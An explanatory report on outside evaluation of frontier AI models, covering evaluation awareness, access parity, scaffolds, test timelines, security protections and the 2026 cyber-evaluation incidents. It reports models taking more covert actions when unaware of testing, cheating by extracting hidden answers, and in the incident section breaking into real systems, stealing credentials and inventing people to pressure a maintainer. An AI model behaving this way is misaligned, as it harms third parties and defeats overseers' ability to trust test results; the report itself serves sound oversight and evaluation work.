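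The evaluator must also assume that the model behaves in the trials as it would in real use. Skilled testers deliberately break this assumption by choosing situations where they expect trouble. They find more faults for the same effort, but the failure rate they measure no longer applies to ordinary users. One failure proves that a fault exists, but passing any number of trials can't rule one out. Casper and colleagues make the more general point that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

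### Why evaluation awareness makes the numbers unreliable

Evaluation awareness can make a model behave differently in tests than in real use, and the evaluator cannot see this from the outputs. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 trials when nothing suggests a test, but never when it recognises one. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 1 of every 10,000 trials, and the evaluator will need about 30,000 trials instead of 3,000 for the same chance of seeing it misbehave. If it recognises every test, no number of trials will be enough. The evaluator doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises, so it can't correct the result.

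This also weakens the main argument for black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes their results as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. That is true if the system responds to a test exactly as it responds to a customer, but evaluators can no longer assume that it does.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 to measure how reasoning about being tested affects its rate of covert actions, the kind of hidden misconduct that tests for scheming are meant to detect. Apollo Research reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed this reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it.

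The researchers changed the reasoning themselves, so the result is stronger evidence than a correlation between talk of tests and good behaviour. In the first comparison, the model misbehaved nearly twice as often without the reasoning about tests. The two comparisons started from different rates, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Even with the inserted reasoning, the model took covert actions in almost a fifth of cases, so ordinary testing can still find serious faults when a model is aware of the test.

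The experiment covered only awareness that o3 put into words, but a model can also represent a situation as a test internally without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in 2026, using automated audits that place the model in staged situations. It first removed the transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. It then used an activation verbalizer to translate the model's activations just before each reply into ordinary language, and another AI model judged whether the translation showed signs of recognising a test.

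In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and refused to buy highly enriched uranium. Its written reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation and treated the request as real, but the verbalizer's description of the model's activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of being tested in 83.0% of its turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. Apollo Research reports unspoken awareness in 6.5% and spoken awareness in 0.8%, so an evaluator who could only read the model's text would have missed most of it. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its staff's everyday use of the model for programming. Only seven, or 0.3%, showed unspoken awareness, and none showed spoken awareness. The method therefore does not detect awareness indiscriminately,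 although Anthropic warns that it might do so more often in real situations with higher stakes.

These figures depend on the verbalizer, whose reliability is uncertain. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but found that it was noisy and that its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Awareness was also not clearly linked to better behaviour, since the model's alignment scores showed no obvious difference in the kinds of scenario where unspoken awareness was especially common.

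Anthropic tested for an effect directly by steering an early version of the model away from its internal representations of being tested or monitored. It also steered the model with unrelated vectors, such as one for the difference between a train arriving and leaving, because any interference with activations might change behaviour. Suppressing awareness of testing moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception increased little, and the steered model still behaved better overall than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

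Apollo Research wants evaluators to assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects any black-box result. That goes further than the evidence, since the effect was large in o3 and modest in Mythos Preview. But an evaluator without access to a new model's internals cannot tell which of the two the model resembles, so the assumption is a reasonable precaution. At the very least, a black-box report on scheming should state that its rates apply to behaviour under test.

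### Equal access, or access that fits the claim

Only Anthropic's staff could do the work on Mythos Preview described above, because it required access to activations and steering. Readers have to take the results on trust, including the reassuring ones. This is the best argument for access parity, the rule that outside evaluators get the same access as the developer's own. Apollo Research's version would give outside evaluators the functional equivalent of any access the company's in-house tests relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

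A parity rule, which gives outside evaluators the same access as the developer's staff, adapts as methods improve, so nobody has to rewrite a list of techniques each year. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows what its staff used, rather than on the evaluator, which would struggle to show what it might have found with tools it never had. The additional risk may be smaller than it looks, because many employees already have this access. One commenter on *Model access for third parties*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a company could keep the increase in risk small if it gave access to one outsider for every five employees who have it.

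The post defines parity more broadly, as a small gap between what a company's employees and outsiders can use. Its main concern is that outside safety researchers will need the best models to speed up their own work. An agreement should treat this need separately from what an evaluator needs. A researcher who wants help with coding needs a capable model and a large usage allowance, while an evaluator may need access to the internals of a version that is useless for everyday work.

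Parity, which gives outside evaluators the same access as the developer's own testers, can require too much access or too little. A team that tests whether a product refuses certain questions doesn't need gradients, and every extra permission is one more thing to secure. But if a developer never examines its models' activations, parity doesn't entitle outsiders to examine them either, so companies with careless in-house testing will have to give evaluators the least access.

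Developers can instead choose the access based on the claim being evaluated. The AEF-1 standard, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The table below lists the recommended type of access for each of six claims, based on the techniques that Casper and colleagues and Tlaie and Farrell list for each type.

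| Claim | Access needed to test it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | Querying | One verified success is enough |
| The product blocks dangerous requests | The release version, with filters that testers can switch off | Testers need to know which layer of protection failed |
| The model cannot do a dangerous task | A helpful-only version and fine-tuning | Refusals or safety training may hide the ability |
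| A particular answer is rarer than 1 in 10,000 | Log-probabilities, or about 30,000 trials | A short test would probably miss it |
| The model behaves well even when it detects no test | An editable chain of thought, activations and steering | The model may recognise a test without mentioning it |
| The model has no hidden trigger for bad behaviour | Activations and gradients | Testers are unlikely to guess the trigger, and even these methods cannot yet prove that there is none |

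Showing that a model is safe requires more access than showing that it is dangerous. A developer that only lets evaluators query its model can still learn about some of the model's faults, but it can't reasonably cite the evaluation as proof that the model lacks an ability or would never deceive anyone.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide what access each claim requires. A developer could word its claims narrowly to avoid giving deeper access, or insist that querying the model is enough. Evaluators may also notice something during a test that no claim covers. For example, an evaluator testing for hacking skills might see signs that the model recognises the test, and need access to its activations to investigate.

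Combining the two rules would deal with most of these problems. The minimum access would depend on the claim being evaluated, whatever access the developer's own staff had used. Parity would apply to the evidence, so whenever a developer cited a result from deeper access, evaluators could get equivalent access to check it. Anthropic could still decline to hand over all of Mythos Preview's activations, but if it relied on its steering experiment in a safety argument, an outside team should be able to repeat the experiment through an endpoint that allows steering, with enough time and documentation to use it.

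Two evaluations from 2026 show how much the minimum access can vary. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version without the usual guardrails. Anthropic's Claude Fable had filters that restricted work on AI research and development, and according to a commenter on *Model access for third parties*, Apollo Research did not have a version without them. Another commenter, who develops evaluation methods at METR, wrote that always being subject to those filters would be "pretty bad" for measuring a model's ability to do AI research. An evaluator with only the filtered version can report how it behaves, but has no basis for saying what the model could do without the filters.

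## Supplying tools, information, computing power and time

An evaluator can measure a model badly even with deep access to the right version. A model that works as an agent needs software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it the task, runs its commands, returns the results and records its work. A poor scaffold lowers the score of a capable model. The evaluator also needs computing power to run the tests, information to interpret them, and time to repeat the ones that go wrong.

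### Scaffolds and settings

Charnock and colleagues note that changing only the scaffold can significantly change a model's performance. Developers can help by sharing the scaffold they use themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent. But a developer's scaffold can also make a model look weaker. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and below an hour with Codex. The comparison is rough because METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR suspects that Codex suits a slightly different kind of work. In a capability test, an evaluator should be able to try both scaffolds and rely on the higher score.

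Outside evaluators also need the developer's settings. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests of GPT-5 at the highest verbosity it had trained the model for, above the "high" setting available to API customers. The coding score in its launch announcement came from the medium setting. An evaluator with only the public API could have mistaken this difference in settings for a difference in ability.

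Small details of an API can also affect how many tokens an evaluation needs. The API METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max didn't let it request several answers at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action. METR compensated by allowing 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far. The tokens beyond 5 million helped only modestly, but METR had to try them to find that out.

Fine-tuning and interpretability work need the most support. Permission to read a model's activations is little use in a one-week test if the evaluator must first write the software to extract them. A developer can save the evaluator that time by sharing its own fine-tuning interface, probes and documentation. METR expects to need stronger elicitation through fine-tuning as models approach dangerous levels of ability.

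### Shared tools and shared blind spots

Free tools reduce the amount of software that evaluators have to build from scratch. UK AISI's Inspect is an open-source framework for writing and running evaluations, so a team can write a test once and run it on many models. Anthropic's Petri uses one AI model to put the tested model through staged conversations and another to score the transcripts. Transluce's Docent helps testers search and summarise large collections of transcripts.

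METR used an Inspect version of three scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did none of these in ten runs of each scenario. METR had already run GPT-5 with the same settings and got the same result, so it could compare the two models directly. Thirty runs without misbehavior are weak evidence, because a model that misbehaved in nearly one run in ten could produce them by chance.

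Automated transcript review saves even more work. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs for cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the test to get a passing score. It flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and confirmed cheating in 14. Counting the 14 as failures reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

This example also shows how outsiders can inherit a developer's blind spots, since one OpenAI model was checking another. If both treat some shortcut as legitimate, the monitor will not flag it and nobody will read the transcript. In an earlier METR test, the monitor caught 95% of known cases of cheating by other models. A GPT-5 monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. These rates are weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

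If Anthropic's staff and an outside team both ran Petri with the same scenarios and the same scoring model, their agreement would add little confidence in the results. The outside team could write some of its own scenarios, use another company's model for scoring, and read a random sample of the transcripts that passed.

### Computing power, rate limits and credits

METR's 385 runs could have used up to 12.3 billion tokens, or 32 million each. Most runs probably used far fewer, but an evaluator has to plan for the maximum. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $61,600. At an assumed limit of one million tokens a minute, it would take more than eight days. An evaluator with eight days of access and an ordinary customer's rate limit might therefore be unable to finish, however large its budget.

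Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that their evaluators faced limits, though higher ones than business customers did. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that it set no limits. OpenAI gave Apollo Research only rate-limited access to GPT-5's internal reasoning, although Apollo's tests consisted of more than 4,600 samples.

OpenAI offers evaluators zero data retention on request, where technically feasible, which keeps their tests private from the company. In November 2025, however, METR could read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning only through a connection without zero data retention, so it had to expose some of its tests to see how the model approached them. The EU code goes further than OpenAI's policy and bars companies from storing or analysing test material without the evaluator's express permission.

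METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given METR access and tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Researchers without a testing agreement have fewer options, though Anthropic and OpenAI have both run programmes through which they can apply for API credits. These credits are better suited to short questions than to long agent tasks, since $1,000 would buy 200 million tokens at the price assumed above, enough for six attempts at METR's full budget. They also do not include access to unreleased models. But researchers who test released models have more freedom to publish, because OpenAI's approval requirement does not cover independent tests of a model it has already deployed. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models after release without the companies'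 involvement.

### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer can share into four types. The table summarizes their scheme and adds what may go wrong when the evaluator has none of that information.

| Type | Basic disclosure | Fuller disclosure | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics; included topics with both harmless and harmful uses | Composition of the datasets, examples, filtering methods | Testing the wrong subjects |
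| Deployment | System prompt (the model's standing instructions) and available tools | Sampling settings, design of the scaffold | Taking an instruction to refuse for a lack of ability |
| In-house tests | Whether any results conflict with the evaluator's | Methods, full reports and transcripts | Overlooking a better elicitation method or a contradictory result |
| Safeguards | List of protections and known weaknesses | Filter thresholds, error rates, safety training data | Attacking one layer of protection and missing a weaker one |

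The fuller disclosures would also help a thief or a competitor, so Charnock and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive ones only under monitoring and for a limited time. Under the EU code, companies are already expected to give evaluators the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had disclosed more than the basic level of information about its training data.

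Evaluators sometimes need information from the developer to interpret a test result. For GPT-5, METR used an automated monitor to review 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging in the model's reasoning. But this finding would have meant little if OpenAI had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, so METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to the summary in OpenAI's system card, the company replied that it had not put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results.

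These answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI "should get a bunch of credit for sharing sensitive information with us". But when METR used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said it had not verified the answers and was assuming they were true, so the evaluation's reliability depended on the accuracy of OpenAI's account of its own training.

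Information from the developer can replace a measurement that fails. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Without those scores, METR would have had much less basis for any conclusion, but because they came from OpenAI, they do not give readers an independent measurement.

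Someone at the developer also has to answer questions and report faults. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison, as used in assessments in other industries. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent its checklist on 5 November and received the most critical answers on 10 November. Those five days were half of the time between METR's first access and its preliminary report. A liaison could collect the answers before the test begins.

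### How much time evaluators get

Under the EU code, an evaluation period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. In one to three weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed runs. Extra information is also less useful if evaluators don't have time to read it.

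The table lists published test periods from shortest to longest. Many come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. These are less certain than the others because miclchen compiled them from system cards and evaluators' reports with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked the results.

| Model | Evaluator | Period before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
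| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| o1-preview | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days, 2–9 April 2026 | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
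| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | More than 3 and up to 5 weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 | Not named | More than 5 weeks | Future of Life Institute |

The two longest periods come from the companies' own survey answers, and outsiders cannot confirm them because neither company named its evaluators. OpenAI's system card and METR's report give different figures for the same work on o3 and o4-mini, which suggests that the two organisations counted different things. Access can also last longer than testing. For Claude Opus 4.5, US CAISI had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of attacks on the safeguards.

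Evaluators can have too little time to assess a model before its launch, as happened to Apollo Research with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. According to miclchen, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Declining was more honest than publishing a shallow result, but it meant the model was released without Apollo's assessment.

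A short test is easier to justify when it builds on a longer one. METR had concluded that improvements on GPT-5 no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 would probably remain safe with respect to the risks it studied. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it then only needed to check whether the new model stayed within that margin.

### The GPT-5 timetable

Dates from miclchen and the version labels in OpenAI's system card give an unusually complete timetable for GPT-5.

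| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | METR receives its first checkpoint |
| 13 July | Date on the ordinary version that SecureBio tested |
| 26 July | Date on the helpful-only version that SecureBio tested |
| 1 August | METR shares preliminary results |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |

METR had 17 weekdays from its first access to its preliminary results, counting both dates, which is three fewer than the EU code's figure. The results came on Friday, 1 August, and the release followed the next Thursday, so OpenAI had three full working days to consider them. That was probably enough time to correct a mistake in the system card or adjust a filter, but hardly enough to retrain the model and have METR test it again. A developer that wants time to act on bad results has to schedule them earlier or agree in advance that the release date can move.

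METR considered even 10 July late for the risks it was studying. It noted in the system card that the best time to act on any serious danger it found would already have passed, because staff could use the model, and thieves could steal it, before release. It wants such assessments to happen before or during training, or to include a margin for later improvements.

### When the checkpoint changes during a test

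More time creates a problem, because the developer may keep changing the model while outsiders test it. According to its record for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second would be the final version. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint's results and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR shared a preliminary report on 14 November.

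METR stated that it obtained its results after the bug notice, except those it clearly labelled as coming from an early checkpoint. The evidence from the early checkpoint included 11 of the 31 AI research task transcripts in which METR examined the model's reasoning.

How well a result from an early checkpoint applies to the final version depends on what it shows. If the checkpoint can plan a cyberattack, the final version probably can too, unless the developer has deliberately removed the ability. If the checkpoint fails, further training may have taught the final version to succeed. Results on refusals and honesty can change in either direction, because developers often work on these late in training.

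When evaluators test for a rare behaviour, a new checkpoint can make most of their earlier trials inapplicable. Suppose they run 3,000 trials and never see the behaviour, but the developer replaces the model after the first 2,000. Only the last 1,000 count for the new version, and these support an upper limit on the behaviour's rate of about 1 in 330 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Repeating a sample of the tests on both versions can reveal a large change but easily misses a small one. Suppose each version passes half of 100 independent trials. The 95% margin of error for the difference between their success rates is

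1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.14

The true rates could therefore differ by up to 14 percentage points. With 400 trials on each version, the margin falls to about 7 points.

In SecureBio's test on human pathogens, the ordinary GPT-5 of 13 July scored 53.7%, while the helpful-only version of 26 July, which never refuses, scored 42.9%. Refusals were rare or absent in these tests, so removing them could do little to raise scores. The helpful-only version of o3 also scored lower than the ordinary one, so the extra training that removes refusals may weaken performance. For GPT-5, the scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from that training and how much from changes OpenAI made between the two dates. A developer that supplies both versions should derive them from the same checkpoint.

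Evaluators usually have to trust the developer about which version will be released. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes access to several checkpoints and gives results for one "stated to be the representative launch candidate". That version refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio's access ended on 9 April 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April. A developer can change a model or its filters in two weeks, so the evaluator needs either a written statement that nothing relevant changed or a few days with the released version.

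Stable access to old versions would let others check the work later. Charnock and colleagues argue that it also makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. The developer could give each checkpoint a permanent identifier, keep the tested versions available for an agreed period, and list in the system card which results belong to which version. As a partial substitute, Anthropic took the first findings from outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tried to reproduce them on both the early snapshots and the final model. This can show whether a known fault survived the last stage of training, but Anthropic does the checking itself and can look only for faults that the evaluators had time to find.

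## Preventing leaks and accidents during outside tests

Letting outsiders test an unreleased model creates two dangers. Secrets may leak, including the model's parameters (also called weights), the developer's training methods, or dangerous answers the model gave during the tests. The test may also harm uninvolved people, for example if a model practising cyberattacks reaches a real company's computers. Restricting what evaluators can see reduces the risk of leaks but does little to prevent such accidents.

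### The Access–Risk Matrix

In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which maps the security risks of giving evaluators access to AI models. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluation organisations. Google supported the project.

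Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Theft means obtaining a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by training another model on its answers (distillation). Reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. Manipulation means changing the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger. Lingering access is access that still works after the test ends. This table rearranges the matrix by rating.

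| Type of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Jailbreaks | Theft, harmful use, stolen credentials, lingering access | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, harmful use, stolen credentials | – |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Manipulation, jailbreaks, harmful use, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | – |
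| Settings, such as the system prompt | – | Jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, harmful use, stolen credentials | Jailbreaks |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, stolen credentials | Manipulation, harmful use |
| Tools and software around the model | Lingering access | Jailbreaks | – |
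| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Theft, manipulation, harmful use, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks |

Hurel and colleagues say the riskiest type of access is the ability to change a model's internals, and the ratings support this. They name querying and access to evaluation data as the least risky, although access to settings has no high ratings. Every type carries some risk. Someone who can only query a model may still collect enough answers to train a copy, and a list of the model's known weaknesses would help an attacker.

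The matrix's ratings are indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of the real examples come from settings other than model evaluation. One of the closest is the leak of Meta's LLaMA, whose full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network after the company gave the model to approved researchers in 2023. The matrix can therefore help a developer choose protections, but not estimate how likely a leak is. It also covers only harm that people cause, deliberately or by mistake, not misbehaviour by the model.

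### What each protection stops and costs

Tlaie and Farrell sort threats to remote evaluations by the attacker's resources and how much the threat depends on intent. No single protection covers all of these threats, which range from an evaluator accidentally posting an access key online to a government's hackers using an unknown software flaw to steal the weights.

With a remote interface, evaluators send requests over a network and never receive the weights. Meta could have avoided the LLaMA leak this way. The interface doesn't prevent distillation, so a developer may also cap the number of requests and look for suspicious patterns. But an evaluator searching for a rare behaviour also sends thousands of similar requests, and a tight cap would stop that work too. A developer can also slow the network connection so that weights take longer to steal. Copying one terabyte of weights takes a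 little over two hours at one gigabit per second and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. The slower connection would also delay an evaluator who needs to download large numbers of activations.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer where data stays hidden even from whoever operates the machine. A developer could load its model's weights into an enclave and an evaluator could load its private test questions, without either seeing the other's material. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising way to protect such inputs, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Very capable attackers may also infer secrets from how long a computer's operations take or how much power it uses. Tlaie and Farrell thought homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without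 decrypting it, was far from ready for modern language models.

Test results can also reveal confidential information. Differential privacy adds random noise to the results so that nobody can infer individual training examples from them. The noise may hide a small difference between two checkpoints, so the method suits summary statistics better than searches for rare failures.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation for security because the company controls the computers, the network and physical access. The evaluators have to travel, work on someone else's equipment and accept that the company may watch them. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought governments would resist compulsory visits by foreign evaluators for fear of espionage, but voluntary visits could go ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have since voluntarily invited evaluators on site.

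Vetting reduces the risk from malicious or careless people. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening the evaluator's staff and assessing its security before granting access. Vetting takes time, can exclude good candidates in a field that has few, and can't prevent honest mistakes, even by experts.

Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their task requires, and only for as long as they need it. A stolen password then exposes less, and keys that expire automatically prevent lingering access. Hurel and colleagues say that stolen credentials and lingering access make every other risk worse, so these inexpensive measures are worth taking in any test. Because evaluators may need more access partway through a test, they and the developer should agree in advance on who can grant it and how quickly that person must respond.

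Audit logs record who used the model, when and how. They rarely stop a leak, but they help investigators find its source. Tlaie and Farrell suggest logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and a digital fingerprint of the model, which lets an evaluator confirm that the developer has not swapped in another version. To keep the evaluator's questions private, the developer could record only accounts, times and volumes while the evaluator stores the content.

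The evaluator's files also need protection, because a transcript of a successful biology or hacking test may contain dangerous instructions. Hurel and colleagues propose rules for storing and deleting such material, and would require evaluators to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. Early deletion would make it harder to defend a disputed finding, so the deletion date should fall some time after publication.

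### The incidents of summer 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began checking its own cyber evaluations on 23 July and stopped all of them the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All six involved a test environment run by Irregular.

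Two other developers and UK AISI later made similar reports. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, dates Meta's disclosure to early August. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* traces the Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic cases to Irregular, and quotes a spokesperson who called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue".

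| Models | Who ran the environment | Dates | How the models reached the internet | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model | Irregular | From April; Anthropic found the cases by 24 July | Access left open by mistake | Break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI models | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Access left open by mistake | Break-in at one real website |
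| A Meta model in development | Irregular | Meta disclosed it in early August | Access left open by mistake | Break-in at a third party's system |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | 25–28 July | Access allowed on purpose | Attempts to deceive real people; no resulting harm found |

In the Anthropic cases, the models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed. The prompt also didn't limit where the models could look.

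In the most serious case, a fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into its infrastructure. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

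The open connection only partly explains these cases. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system but carried on. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it had also blamed two alignment problems: the models' motivated reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and their willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

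Such cases are easy to miss. They made up six of the 141,006 runs, so someone who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

UK AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human maintainer refused the code.

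Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. It went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates aren't a clean comparison of the models because the runs affected one another. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that the other company's agent had left in public.

UK AISI found several causes. Some prompts contained errors that made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The agents had no instructions on how they could use the internet. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitor for watching the test as it ran. Its general security system raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

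### What Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI changed

Anthropic had resumed outside cyber evaluations by 31 August, when it set out the conditions for them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows itself:

- The test runs in a hardened, isolated environment without internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
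- Under close supervision, the evaluator first has the model look for a way out of the environment.
- The evaluator confirms that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't.
- Every prompt states the targets, permitted actions and limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, ends any run that goes out of bounds and alerts a person.

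These practices address the known causes, but they may make tests less realistic. A model without internet access may seem less capable than it would be if an attacker used it, and explicit limits may help it recognise that it is being tested. To try to keep some realism, UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer network controls and live monitoring.

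OpenAI's changes were less specific at first. On 4 August it promised to review how it identifies high-risk evaluations, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. In another August post, it said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work, which leaves more to the evaluator than the commitments Anthropic asked for. Irregular added safeguards to its environment and is preparing a white paper on running cyber tests safely.

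The dates also suggest a gap in communication. Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests on 23 July, UK AISI started its evaluation on 25 July, and Anthropic did not publish its findings until 30 July. An immediate warning to everyone testing the same models would have given UK AISI a reason to reconsider its settings.

### Who is responsible for a shared environment

Hurel and colleagues assign every technical protection to the developer, and most procedures and contract terms to both sides. This division works when the developer hosts the test. But in the summer's incidents, Irregular and UK AISI ran the test environments, so the developers did not control the most important network connections.

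A more practical rule is that whoever controls a safeguard is responsible for it and the other side checks it. Under this rule, Irregular would be responsible for the open connection, and Anthropic for a prompt that described the environment wrongly. Both would be responsible for the missing checks, since Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have tested the connection or reviewed the records more thoroughly. UK AISI would be responsible for allowing internet access and for its prompts. The developers would be responsible for agreeing to switch off their filters without asking how UK AISI would contain the models.

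As long as the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also cut the connection, wherever the test takes place. It should therefore be able to stop a dangerous run even if the evaluator's environment fails.

Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is sensible for a company that supplies the same models to several testers, but it doesn't settle who would compensate a victim. The public accounts by Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI don't assign legal liability. A contract should assign it before the test and name who will warn the people affected.

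### Whether security justifies less access

Developers can reasonably argue for restricting access. Each additional person with deep access is another target for thieves, and a stolen model can't be recalled. The summer's incidents also showed that a competent evaluator can lose control of a model even when no attacker is involved. RUSI's first recommendation is nevertheless that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

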